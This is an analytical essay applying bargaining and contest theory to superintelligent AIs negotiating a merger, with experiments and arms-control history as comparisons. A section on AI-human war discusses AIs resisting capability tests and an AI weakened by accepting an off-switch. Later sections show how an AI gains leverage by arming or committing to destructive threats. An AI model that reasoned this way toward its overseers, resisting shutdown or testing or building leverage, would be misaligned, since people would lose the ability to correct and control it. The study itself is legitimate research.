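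Even perfect prediction leaves an incentive to prepare, though it shifts from weapons to whatever determines who would win the race. Suppose one AI develops a way to make weapons with a quarter of the resources. In the guns-and-butter model at m = 1, its predicted chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds. If the merger divides resources by the predicted odds, the AI would gain by spending up to 50 units on this method, even though nobody will ever use it. If the merger instead gives each side its predicted payoff from the race plus half of what they save by skipping it, the limit is about 29 units. The rival can do the same, and if both succeed, the odds are even again and both have wasted what they spent.

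The amount wasted depends on what the AIs build. General-purpose factories and computers would improve the predicted position of an AI that would otherwise run short of resources in the race, and the successor could use them afterwards. The successor could use weapons designs only against outsiders. Useful work may also worsen an AI's predicted position, since in the guns-and-butter model an AI that becomes better at ordinary production is less likely to win.

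### Bargaining between AIs and people

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AIs of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with human goals. Goldstein leaves out far more powerful AIs because bargaining theory explains little about conflicts in which one side can hardly hurt the other.

He expects the two sides to disagree about their odds of winning. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, there has been no earlier war between AIs and people to learn from, and people may be too confident to accept AIs as parties they can bargain with. Two superintelligences might avoid some of these errors, but they too would have no earlier wars between systems like themselves to learn from.

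Commitment may be the harder problem. Goldstein expects AIs to grow more powerful, perhaps in sudden jumps or by improving themselves, so people couldn't rely on them to accept today's terms later. Some of the most important disputes would also be about power. Giving an AI a limited right to improve itself means accepting a limited shift in power, and an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Splitting the difference works badly when each concession changes the odds that the next bargain depends on. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which is about states racing to build superintelligence, also treats commitment problems as the more serious of Fearon's two causes.

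Goldstein also thinks a war between AIs and people would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, while its opponent gets 0.3. Each would hold back if it expected the other to. Human enemies form such expectations around borders, cities and civilians, but AIs may have nothing equivalent. Without such expectations, the fraction of the resource that war destroys, which the earlier calculations took as known, would be uncertain too.

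His proposals include capping the growth of AI capabilities, giving AIs a territory of their own, expanding trade with them and admitting them to democratic institutions. He also recommends measuring more accurately what AIs could do in a war, so that both sides can agree on the odds. But Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too, because tests accurate enough to settle the odds could also show people where an AI is weakest. That would give the AI a reason to resist the tests even if it had no plans to attack.

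## Does the rule for dividing the gains change how much each side arms?

Two AIs that can't limit each other's weapons might still agree on a rule for sharing what peace saves. Nash's rule leads to less arming than dividing the savings in proportion to each side's odds of winning, because part of each Nash share doesn't depend on strength. Some other bargaining rules weaken the link between arms and shares further.

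### Three more bargaining rules

The rules start from two pairs of payoffs. The disagreement point here is what each side expects from war. The *ideal payoffs* are the most each side could get from a deal that left its rival no worse off than war would. In the running example, with linear utility and 60-40 odds, the war payoffs are 0.48 and 0.32, so the ideal payoffs are 0.68 and 0.52.

*Split-the-surplus* gives each side the same gain over war. *Equal sacrifice* leaves each side short of its ideal payoff by the same amount. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* rule gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had.

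In the linear example, all three rules produce the same shares as Nash's rule, 0.58 and 0.42. Allison (2015), in *Essays on Competition and Conflict*, points out that the well-known rules always give the same division when one party can transfer utility to the other at a constant rate. The choice between them matters only if the Pareto frontier is curved, as it is with square-root utility. The table below uses the example with square-root utility, and war still destroys a fifth of the resource. The last column comes from the guns-and-butter model at m = 1, where each side starts with 100 units.

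| Rule | Paperclip maker's share at 60% odds | Share at 70% odds | Each side's arms, equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 62.5% | 74.5% | 56 |
| Nash | 59.2% | 68.3% | 48 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 59.0% | 67.8% | 47 |
| Equal sacrifice | 56.4% | 62.9% | 39 |

If the paperclip maker raises its chance of winning a fight by 10 percentage points, its share of the universe grows by 12 percentage points under split-the-surplus and 6.5 under equal sacrifice. Equal rivals who expected to fight would each spend 67 units on arms. They spend less than that under every rule here, but they still waste a lot on arms even under equal sacrifice.

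### Why equal sacrifice discourages arming

Anbarci and colleagues proved the ranking in a richer model. Two sides each own some land and labour, and they dispute a further piece of land. Each divides its labour between producing guns and producing butter. They choose their guns first, because they cannot contract over them, and then divide the disputed land by a rule both know in advance. Extra land brings diminishing returns, so both prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average.

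When the two sides are identical, they build the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each side gets half of the disputed land under all three rules, so building fewer guns leaves it more labour for butter, and both sides do best under equal sacrifice. Bargaining theory normally takes the possible outcomes as fixed, so a rule that is better for one party is worse for the other. Here both sides can gain from the same change of rule because the rule also affects how much there is to divide.

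Making one more gun takes labour that would have made butter, and the amount of butter lost is the same under every rule. The proof compares this loss with the extra land the gun brings. Under split-the-surplus, a gun raises its owner's war payoff and lowers the rival's, so the division has to shift until both sides' gains over war are equal again.

Under equal sacrifice, a gun affects the division only through the ideal payoffs. If the gun lowers the rival's war payoff, its owner could in principle leave the rival with less land. But a rival at its minimum has little land and values each acre highly, so it could give up only a small plot before it preferred war. The owner, at its ideal, would already have plenty of land and would gain little from that plot, so its ideal payoff rises by less than the rival's war payoff fell. In the square-root example, near equal strength, the ideal payoffs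 move half as much as the war payoffs. The effect under Kalai-Smorodinsky is a weighted average of the effects under the other two rules. With linear utility, an acre is worth the same to everyone, however much land they have, so the ideal payoffs move as much as the war payoffs and the rules coincide.

The proof covers only identical sides. Anbarci and colleagues simulated unequal sides and found that the ranking failed only when the differences were substantial. In those cases, sometimes no single rule was best for both sides, but neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai-Smorodinsky was ever best for both.

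AIs with different goals would also have trouble using split-the-surplus or equal sacrifice, because these rules compare one side's gains or losses with the other's, which requires a common unit. Both sides in the model consume the same butter, but paperclips and thumbtacks have no such unit. If the thumbtack maker counted its tacks singly instead of by the thousand, equal sacrifice would give it almost its ideal payoff, while split-the-surplus would leave it barely better off than war. Kalai-Smorodinsky avoids this problem because it compares each side's gain only with that side's own maximum, but it reduces arming by just one unit compared with Nash.

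The AIs could instead measure gains in shares of the resource, with each side counting war as the guaranteed share it values as much as war. The frontier is then a straight line, the rules again give the same division, and each side spends 44 units on arms in the square-root example. That is probably the best they could do with these rules unless they found another common measure.

### When peace allows trade

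In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, countries can trade only if they settle. Each country turns its share of the contested pool into an input that only it can make, and both inputs can go into the final product, butter. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is very large, the inputs are nearly interchangeable and trade adds almost nothing. As σ falls towards 1, each country depends more on the other's input. When the pool is divided equally, trade multiplies each country's consumption by 2^(1/(σ − 1)).

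Take σ = 3, where the multiplier is the square root of 2, about 1.41. In war each country spends half of its resources R on arms, since the contest function has m = 1. Under split-the-surplus, the equilibrium is

G = R / (1 + 2^(1/(σ − 1)))

which is R/2.41, or 0.41R. Nash's rule adds a third term to the denominator, σ(2^(1/(σ − 1)) − 1)/(σ − 1)², which is about 0.31 here. Arms fall to R/2.72, or 0.37R. Equal sacrifice has no such formula, but solving the equations numerically gives 0.31R. If each country starts with 100 units, it ends up with 50 from war, 83 under split-the-surplus, 90 under Nash and 97 under equal sacrifice. Two unarmed countries would have 141 each.

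The table gives each side's arms out of 100 units for other values of σ.

| σ | Multiplier from trade | Split-the-surplus | Nash | Equal sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.19 | 46 | 44 | 43 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 41 | 37 | 31 |
| 2 | 2 | 33 or 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 20 or 0 | 4 | 0 |

The choice of rule hardly affects arming when trade matters little. But trade matters a lot at σ = 2, where a country that owned the whole pool and had nobody to trade with would consume exactly as much as one that owned half and traded. Because a country needs a trading partner, its best possible deal would leave its rival about 15% of the pool. Garfinkel and Syropoulos conclude that when σ is 2 or less, the ideal payoffs no longer depend on the war payoffs, so guns bring no benefit under equal sacrifice and neither country arms. Nash's rule always leads to some arming because it uses the war payoffs directly.

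Split-the-surplus has two equilibria when σ is between 1.5 and 2. If the rival has no arms, a first gun isn't worth making, because it would secure most of the pool but leave the rival with too little to trade. If the rival is armed, arming is the best reply. Garfinkel and Syropoulos expect countries that can talk to each other to settle on the unarmed equilibrium.

The result for equal sacrifice may be too optimistic near σ = 2. The argument concerns small changes from equal arsenals, but the first gun against an unarmed rival raises its owner's chance of victory from one half to certainty. If an ideal deal must still leave each side its war payoff, a direct calculation at σ = 2 gives the country with that gun about 60% of the pool and 9% more consumption. On this calculation, unarmed peace is secure only when σ is below about 1.65, where even a country certain to win would get less from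 war than from its rival's favourite deal.

### What a merger offers in place of trade

Merged AIs would have nobody to trade with inside the merger. The closest equivalent to trade is whatever the successor can do with the combined resources that the winner of a war couldn't do with them. In Alexander's universe of iron and brass, a paperclip maker that conquered everything without any damage would make 300 crates of paperclips. At even odds, it expects 150 crates from war, compared with 200 from a merger. That gain of one third corresponds to a σ of about 3.4, where all three rules in the last table lead to substantial arming.

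The AIs' situation would resemble the case of σ below 2 only if the paperclip maker got more paperclips from a merger on equal terms than from owning the entire universe. The thumbtack maker would need to contribute something valuable that a war would destroy, perhaps a method that the paperclip maker couldn't rediscover. Countries may well depend on each other like this, since a conqueror can't easily reproduce another country's skills and firms. But a superintelligence might be able to copy or reinvent whatever its rival knew, so trade seems a weak reason to expect AIs to stay unarmed.

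The iron and brass example also reverses part of the ranking. Nash's rule stays at the corner of the frontier, with 200 crates each, for any odds between about 44% and 56%, so a small lead in arms gains a side nothing, though a larger lead still helps. Split-the-surplus and equal sacrifice both move away from the corner as soon as one side has a lead. The ranking that puts equal sacrifice first depends on a smooth frontier.

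### Talks and mediators when arms are secret

In the models so far, each side can see the other's arms. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) considers rivals who arm in secret. Each side either pays a fixed cost to become strong or stays weak. Both then demand a share of the prize, and they go to war if their demands are incompatible.

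Suppose that arming costs 6% of the prize, a strong side beats a weak one three times in four, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. By the paper's formulas, each side arms with a probability of 40%. War breaks out only when both have armed, which happens 16% of the time.

If the two sides first talk and tell each other how strong they are, some pairs of strong rivals can settle. But the danger of meeting another strong side had discouraged arming, and talks reduce that danger. If one in seven such pairs settles, each side arms with a probability of 47%, and the overall chance of war rises to about 19%. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that this happens whenever direct talks make peace more likely for a given level of arms, provided that arming is neither too cheap nor too expensive and a strong side gains enough from fighting a weak one.

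A mediator can avoid this effect by hearing each side in private and revealing only part of what it learns. When just one side is strong, the best mediator in this example proposes a 60-40 split nine times out of ten and an even split otherwise. A strong side that receives the even proposal can't tell whether its rival is weak, so it accepts. On average, a strong side does no better than it would by fighting, while a weak side does better than it would in direct talks. Each side therefore has less to gain from arming. The probability that it arms falls to 36%, and the chance of war falls to 11%.

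This mediator has no army or money to enforce a deal, but it must be willing to walk out. In the example, it walks out in more than four fifths of the cases where both sides claim to be strong, because otherwise weak sides would also claim to be strong. Meirowitz and colleagues show that, in their model, even an institution designed to discourage arming couldn't do better without its own source of information or money. Other forms of mediation may still encourage preparation. Canidio and Esteban's *Benevolent Mediation* gives the example of a trade union that builds up a strike fund before negotiations so that everyone expects a longer strike if the talks fail.

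It would be hard to keep one side's weakness secret in a value handshake, because the AIs have to check each other's goals and the successor's design before they hand anything over. If those checks also reveal their arms, a strong AI that has accepted an even split will discover that its rival is weak and can reopen the bargaining. To prevent this, either the mediator's terms would have to become binding before the checks began, or the checks would have to reveal goals without revealing arms.

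### Choosing a rule once one side is stronger

Equal rivals who haven't armed yet have the same reason to prefer a rule that gives less weight to arms. Once one has pulled ahead, their interests diverge. At 70% odds in the square-root example, the paperclip maker gets 74.5% of the universe under split-the-surplus and 62.9% under equal sacrifice. Agreeing to equal sacrifice would mean giving up almost 12% of the universe without recovering the resources it has already put into weapons.

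Garfinkel and Syropoulos find a similar conflict in their numerical work. When one country is so much larger that the other has run out of resources for arms, the smaller country still likes equal sacrifice best and split-the-surplus least. The larger country may rank the rules in the opposite order, so there may be no rule both would choose.

Allison suggests that the weaker side could insist on ordinary haggling, in which a randomly chosen side makes each offer and either side may start a war instead of waiting. A side's war payoff then affects the terms only if that side would rather fight than keep talking. When the sides have similar arms, neither would, so a small increase in arms gains nothing. If war would destroy more than half of the prize and both sides are patient enough, neither arms at all, because even a certain winner would keep less than half by fighting. Treutlein's argument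 for Nash's rule as a prediction assumes that talks may collapse after each rejected offer. Allison finds that haggling leads to less arming than Nash's rule even with this risk, as long as the sides also prefer to receive their shares sooner.

Allison argues that the weaker side would prevail because a formal rule such as Nash's needs both sides' consent. But the stronger side could also refuse to haggle. Its willingness to refuse depends on what it could gain by fighting, and Schaller and Skaperdas show that this limits any rule that disregards strength. In one version of their model, the weaker side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the stronger side gets nothing beyond its war payoff. The stronger side then almost always prefers to plan for conflict from the beginning.

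The parties would therefore need to adopt the rule before either had a clear lead, and then keep to it. Anbarci and colleagues think that norms may help them do this. They begin with Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, which renounces the threat or use of force in international disputes, and suggest that diplomats who condemn threats may be helping to maintain such a norm. They also observe that countries that condemn threats continue to arm, and Japan itself has armed forces.

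Hoffmann (2007), in *The Social Benefit of War*, finds that settlement between identical rivals is always better than war when an outside party enforces the agreement at no cost, but that war can be better for both when they must enforce it themselves. A completed merger removes this problem. Until then, an AI that agreed to equal sacrifice when the two were equal can build up a lead and demand split-the-surplus instead.

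## Do people and states arm when they expect to bargain?

The calculations so far assume that each side works out its best level of arms and expects its rival to do the same. Economists have tested parts of the theory on university students playing for small sums of money. States have also built up weapons before negotiations, and some officials said openly that they wanted better terms.

### Buying arms before a settlement

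*The Costs of Conflict*, by Smith, Houser and colleagues, reports the experiment most like a value handshake. Pairs drawn from 108 students at George Mason University competed for a prize of 100 points in each round of a match, and matches lasted an average of four rounds. Each student first bought up to five units of arms and saw what the other had bought. The two could then divide the prize in proportion to their arms or fight for it, with each student's chance of winning equal to their share of the arms. If either chose to fight, they fought. A settlement lasted for the rest of the match, but both students had to pay for their arms again every round. The winner of a fight took all the later prizes and paid for arms only once.

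In one version, a fight permanently destroyed 10 points of the prize for every unit of arms. In the other, a fight destroyed 10 points no matter how heavily armed the students were. Arms cost either 10 or 30 points a unit.

| Points a fight destroys | Price of a unit | Predicted arms | Average arms bought | Predicted outcome | How often students chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per unit of arms | 10 | 2 | 3.03 | Settlement | 38% |
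| 10 per unit of arms | 30 | 1 | 1.99 | Fight | 55% |
| 10 in total | 10 | 5 | 3.85 | Fight | 72% |
| 10 in total | 30 | 3 | 2.65 | Fight | 70% |

The theory predicts a settlement only in the first row, and there the students bought 50% more arms than it predicted. But under the payoffs that Smith and colleagues list, three units each is also an equilibrium. A student who expects the other to buy three does equally well with two or three, and worse with any other number. The average therefore fits the theory, but at the more wasteful of the two equilibria. Over four rounds, two students who settled would have made 200 points each if unarmed, 120 with two units each, and 80 with three.

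The other rows fit less well. The predictions range from one unit to five, but the averages range only from two to about four. Careless choices would also have pulled the averages towards the middle of the range. The experimenters rounded any loss in a match up to zero, which made heavy spending safer than it should have been. At the higher price, about 30% of results were losses.

At the lower price, students chose to fight about half as often when more arms meant more damage. In that version, they also fought less when arms were cheap, because they bought more of them and a fight would have destroyed more. Arms therefore made settlement more attractive, but buying them used up much of what there was to share.

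Overspending is common in such experiments. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) had students compete for a prize of 60 points by spending points on their chances of winning. The theory predicts that each will spend 15. They spent 29.3 on average, leaving each pair with only 1.4 of the 60. In the earlier experiments they review, spending exceeded the prediction by 50% to 200%. One explanation is that people enjoy winning for its own sake, since in some experiments they have spent money competing for a prize worth nothing.

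### Arming out of fear

Students also arm when there is no money to gain from it. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) let 228 students in Australia earn a few dollars a round from lotteries. In each of twelve rounds, a student could also buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A student with more rockets than the other could pay AU$1.50 to strike, which wiped out the other's past earnings and nine tenths of any future ones. If they had equal numbers, a strike ruined both. Striking earned the attacker no money, so players who cared only about money should never have struck or bought rockets.

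The students bought an average of 7.2 rockets each, and 13 of the 29 pairs ended in a strike. In 12 of the other pairs, both students bought a rocket in every round and stayed level to the end. When one student started half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be level, 21 of 30 pairs ended in a strike. Spending on rockets fell to AU$2.43 per student, though part of the fall probably came from strikes ending races early.

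In another version, neither student could see how many rockets the other had. Only 3 of 29 pairs then ended in a strike, but the students still bought 7.6 rockets each on average. Secrecy made attacks rarer but did not reduce spending on rockets. The drop in attacks fits Coe and Vaynman's warning that inspections can make an attack more tempting.

### How much strength improves the terms

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested how closely people's shares follow their disagreement payoffs. Subjects bargained over a known sum against changing opponents, and each pair knew what both would get if they failed to agree. Those payoffs were unequal and varied at random. When either side's disagreement payoff changed, agreements moved only about half as much as the theory predicts. The same happened in free bargaining and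 in a game where both sides simply name a demand, and experience did not remove the effect. Risk aversion cannot explain it, but some concern for the other person's payoff can.

In the running example, a rise in the paperclip maker's odds from 60% to 70% would then gain it 4% of the universe instead of 8%. Halving the response would also reduce arming. In the guns-and-butter model at m = 1, with war destroying a fifth of the pool, each side's spending under the Nash rule falls from 44 units in 100 to 29. This assumes both sides foresee the weaker response and spend accordingly, which the students who overspent in other experiments might not do.

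Kimbrough and Sheremeta also found that students cared about equal shares. In one version of their game, one student could offer the other a share of the prize in return for giving up the contest, and acceptance was binding. In theory, a fight is worth 15 to each student, so the first should offer 15 and the second should accept immediately. The average offer was 26.2. Students rejected almost a third of the offers, and the rejected offers averaged 23.3, even though students who went on to fight earned only about 3.5. The experiment shows how students treated the war payoff, but because they bought arms only after talks failed, it doesn't test whether they would arm in advance to improve that payoff.

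Abbink and colleagues let students arm and bargain at the same time. In the version where one student started half a rocket ahead, they gave each pair AU$7 to divide in each round. Strikes fell from 70% of pairs to 27%, because a strike now ended the bargaining too. Among the pairs that stayed at peace, 89% of the bargains were equal splits. Each additional rocket cost a dollar and went with its owner demanding about 3 cents more, which would add up to less than 40 cents over eleven later rounds. Students still bought an average of 3.3 rockets each, apparently for safety rather than leverage.

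That result is consistent with the contest models. A strike brought the attacker no money, so the threat to fire the rockets was not credible, and the theory allowed almost any division. In a value handshake, by contrast, the stronger AI could take what it demands. No experiment described here combines unrestricted bargaining with arms that a player can profit from using, the combination that matters most for the handshake.

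### Fighting to avoid the next round

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested whether having to pay for arms again every round leads people to fight, using 72 students in Los Angeles. Each pair of students either split a 100-point prize or fought for it. Each student had to spend exactly 30 points on arms. A fight destroyed 30 points in the first round, but the winner then took the whole prize in every later round without paying for arms again.

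With only one round, each student could expect 20 points from a split and 5 from a fight. With a 75% chance of each further round, they could expect 80 from a split and 155 from a fight. The theory predicts that everyone will split in the first case and fight in the second, switching once the chance of another round passes one third. Students chose to fight 27% of the time when there was no further round, 63% when the chance of one was 50%, and 66% when it was 75%. Either student could start a fight, so only 51%, 13% and 8% of pairs settled, respectively.

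Expected shifts in power have a similar effect. In an experiment by Tingley, war became more likely when a player who stood to lose bargaining strength thought a later round was more probable. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had a rising side make offers to a declining side, which could accept or fight. Wars were less common when the shift was smaller or when the rising side could commit to its later behaviour.

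Repeated play can also reduce fighting if the loser survives to meet the winner again. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2014) found that repetition considerably reduced spending on weapons in a version of the guns-and-butter game. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, though often only after heavy fighting at the start. The loser of a war between superintelligences probably wouldn't survive to play again, so McBride and Skaperdas's game is the better comparison.

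Some students made peace even when agreements weren't binding. In another version of Kimbrough and Sheremeta's game, a student could accept a payment and still fight. The theory predicts that nobody will pay, but 68.5% of proposers offered something. Only 14% of pairs avoided the contest, but those who fought spent less than students who had no chance to make offers. *Why can't we be friends?* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2014) found that pairs were 44% more likely to avoid conflict when students had earned their roles than when the experimenters assigned the roles at random.

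### The Washington Naval Conference

States have far more at stake than students. The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22 is one of the clearest cases of rivals bargaining over arms while building them. The United States had adopted a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916. Japan planned eight of each, and its navy was taking about a third of the state budget. Britain ordered four very large battlecruisers in 1921.

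The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), including many still under construction. The American share was 30 ships, 15 of them unfinished, and the United States had already spent more than $300 million on its building programme.

The treaty eventually allowed 525,000 tons of capital ships each to the United States and Britain, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. Hughes wanted the ratios to follow existing strength, and the Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done. This helped the United States obtain equality with Britain, which had more completed ships. It also put Japan at about 60% of American strength. Japan's delegates disputed the method and asked for 70%. But American codebreakers were reading their telegrams,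 so Hughes knew that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to. Japan accepted, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

France, which had stopped building capital ships during the First World War, did worse than its existing fleet would suggest. It initially kept capital ships totalling about 44% of the American tonnage, but its permanent limit was only a third of the American one. The terms seem to have reflected each country's recent building and ability to build more, as well as its existing ships.

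This doesn't show that anyone started building in order to bargain. The American programme began during the war, five years before the conference. By 1921 Congress was reluctant to pay for finishing it, so Hughes may have traded away ships that the United States would never have completed. Even so, the unfinished ships got the United States better terms.

The limits on capital ships held. Britain, the United States and Japan started only the few new ones that the treaty allowed until the limits expired at the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. But the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, and all five countries began building ships of about that size. By 1930 Japan had built or was building twelve cruisers with eight-inch guns, and the British Empire had fifteen.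 The US Congress approved eight in 1924 and fifteen more in 1929, although the United States did not build all of them. France and Italy eventually built seven each.

A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. At the next one, in London in 1930, Japan secured the right to almost 70% as much tonnage as the United States in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, compared with the 60% it had accepted for capital ships. The United States also agreed to delay its last three large cruisers. Japan had other reasons for insisting on 70%, but because it had started building early, it already had most of the ships it was asking to keep.

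### Bargaining chips in the SALT talks

During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, which began in 1969, American officials defended some weapons programmes as "bargaining chips". They argued that these programmes were worth funding partly because the United States could give them up in return for Soviet concessions.

Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, is the best example of a bargaining chip that was traded. It survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, and the Nixon administration later told senators that cutting it would weaken the American negotiators. The original plan had up to twelve sites. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two, and a protocol in 1974 reduced this to one. The United States completed its site in North Dakota and closed it within months. How much the United States gained in return for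 limiting Safeguard is uncertain, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to fear a race in missile defences, and opposition in Congress might have stopped the programme anyway.

The United States kept its multiple-warhead missiles, each of which could strike several targets. It began deploying them in 1970, during the talks, and the 1972 agreements did not limit them. The Soviet Union deployed its own within a few years. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side, said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

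The long-range cruise missile shows how a bargaining chip can become too valuable to trade. Kissinger supported it in 1973 as a chip for the second round of SALT talks, but by the time they ended in 1979, the armed forces wanted to keep it. The resulting treaty, which the Senate never ratified, would have delayed deployment of the land-based and sea-based versions only until the end of 1981. The United States deployed both during the 1980s and gave up the land-based ones in a separate treaty in 1987.

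Even a successful agreement could increase spending on other weapons. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, made his support for the 1972 agreements depend on funding for a new missile submarine and a new bomber. It is unclear from the public record how many of these programmes existed for the sake of the talks, because calling a weapon a bargaining chip also helped to get it funded.

### Rivals who bargain only once

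In a survey of the early experiments on conflict, Abbink warns that the artificial setting of a laboratory may limit how far the results apply outside it. They are even harder to apply to superintelligences. An AI that values only paperclips need not enjoy winning or have the students' concern for equal shares, which weakened the effect of strength on the terms. Removing the concern for equal shares would strengthen the incentive to arm, but removing the enjoyment of winning would reduce the overspending, so the laboratory averages don't show whether AIs would arm more or less than people.

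Some of the students' behaviour did not depend on human tastes. When McBride and Skaperdas made fighting the better choice, most students fought, and an agent that calculated more accurately would presumably fight more consistently. None of these experiments offered a permanent merger, which would end spending on arms. In Smith and colleagues' game, accurate calculation would not have been enough to avoid waste, because two units each and three units each were both equilibria. Two AIs would still need to coordinate on two.

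The states at Washington and London also knew there would be another conference. Japan could accept 60% in battleships, build cruisers, and ask for more eight years later. After a permanent merger, neither AI can renegotiate, so each has more reason to build up its position beforehand. Any limits agreed before the merger would have to cover everything that affects the terms, or the AIs would compete in whatever the limits left out, as the states did with cruisers.

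The problem may be even worse for AIs than the SALT record suggests. The United States kept its cruise missiles partly because its armed forces had come to want them for their own sake. An AI with a single goal would have no such attachment to its weapons and could give them all up for a good enough offer. A rival would then have more reason to offer concessions for their removal, so the AI would have more reason to build them.

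## What can a party gain by threatening to destroy what the other values?

The weapons in the earlier calculations raise their owner's chance of winning a war. But an AI can also improve its terms with a weapon that can't help it win, as long as the weapon would hurt the rival badly enough. In the running example, an AI that is certain to lose a war still gets half of the value the war would destroy by bargaining, so it gains from making the war more destructive than it otherwise would be.

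Game theorists distinguish between fixed and variable threats. With fixed threats, the situation alone determines what each side gets if talks fail. With variable threats, each side can choose a way to retaliate and commit itself to using it, so the two sides compete to set the disagreement point. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) takes the distinction from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

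### Nash's threat game

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his bargaining solution to situations in which threats matter. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail. These commitments determine a pair of payoffs, t₁ and t₂, which the sides then use as the disagreement point for the bargaining solution. Each side chooses its threat for its effect on the settlement and does not expect to carry it out.

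The model is simplest when payoffs are transferable, meaning that one side can hand some of its payoff to the other at a constant rate. Money works this way, and so do shares of the universe if both AIs have linear utility. Let S be the largest total that the two can achieve together. Nash's rule gives each side its threat payoff plus half of what the agreement adds, so the first side receives

t₁ + (S − t₁ − t₂)/2 = (S + t₁ − t₂)/2

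Threats don't change S, so the first side wants t₁ − t₂ to be as large as possible and the second wants it to be as small as possible. Each picks the threat that maximises its own disagreement payoff minus the other's, which means that lowering the rival's payoff by one unit helps it as much as raising its own by one unit.

Suppose one side finds an act that would lower its own payoff by 1 and its rival's by 100. Committing to this act raises the difference t₁ − t₂ by 99, so that side's settlement rises by half of that, 49.5, and its rival's falls by the same amount. The side therefore gains from building the means to carry out the act if building them lowers its payoff by less than 49.5.

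If both sides acquire the means to destroy what the other values, the effects on the difference between their disagreement payoffs cancel, and the settlement returns to what it was. Suppose building the means reduces a side's payoff by 10. A side that builds alone gains 39.5 after that reduction, while its rival loses 49.5. If both build, each loses 10. Each side is 39.5 better off building whatever the other does, so both build.

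They also face a much worse outcome if the talks fail. Each would then lose 1 by carrying out its own threat and 100 from the other's. Nash's model leaves out this loss because its talks always succeed. With a 10% chance of failure, each side's expected loss would be about 10, as much as the weapons cost.

With this kind of arming, doubling the threatened harm doubles the concession, until the target has nothing left to concede. In the contest models, by contrast, the returns to arming eventually diminish, because a side that is almost certain to win gains little from another weapon.

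### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, turn this logic into a general formula, the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. In their example, two hot-dog vendors in a beach town each choose daily between the beach, with 200 customers, and the airport, with 80. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where the first makes $300 and the second makes $100. They would make the most in total, $680, if the $3 vendor went to the beach and the $1 vendor went to the airport.

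The formula divides the vendors' game into two simpler games. In the cooperative game, both receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing and can get $340 each. In the competitive game, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one vendor's gain is the other's loss. Both choose the beach, which is worth +$100 to the $3 vendor and −$100 to the $1 vendor. Adding the two results gives a CoCo value of $440 for the $3 vendor and $240 for the $1 vendor. To reach this split, the $3 vendor makes $600 at the beach and pays the other $160 to stay at the airport.

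When side payments are possible, the solutions that Nash, Selten and Howard Raiffa proposed separately all give this answer. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) found a simple formula for the corresponding value with any number of players.

Neither vendor makes a threat in the ordinary sense, since both would go to the beach anyway. But suppose the $1 vendor finds a way to ruin the day's trade, so that neither vendor earns anything. Doing so would cost the $1 vendor the $100 it could have made at the beach, but it would also reduce the difference between their payoffs from $200 to zero, and the CoCo value would become $340 each. The $1 vendor would therefore gain $100 a day from having this ability, even though it would never want to use it.

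Under the CoCo value, a player gains as much by withholding a harm as by doing a favor. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one player can make a sacrifice that costs it $1 and brings the other $3. The other player pays $2 for the sacrifice, so both end up $1 better off. If the sacrifice is replaced with an act that costs the first player $1 and the other $3, the other player pays $1 to prevent it. The first player still gains $1, but the other now loses $1.

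In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that if everyone adopted the CoCo value, they would all have a reason to invent worse and worse ways to hurt their rivals, purely to influence negotiations. Under the CoCo value, a party gains $500 from having an option that it is indifferent to but that a rival would pay $1,000 to avoid.

Kalai and Kalai derive their formula from five axioms, and Diffractor blames the one that says a new option can never reduce its owner's payoff. Kalai and Kalai defend this axiom by arguing that an arbiter should reward people for revealing their options, or at least not punish them, because this maximizes the total payoff. That is a good reason when the option is productive. Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If your car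 has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. If you then get a wheel, your opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves you worse off.

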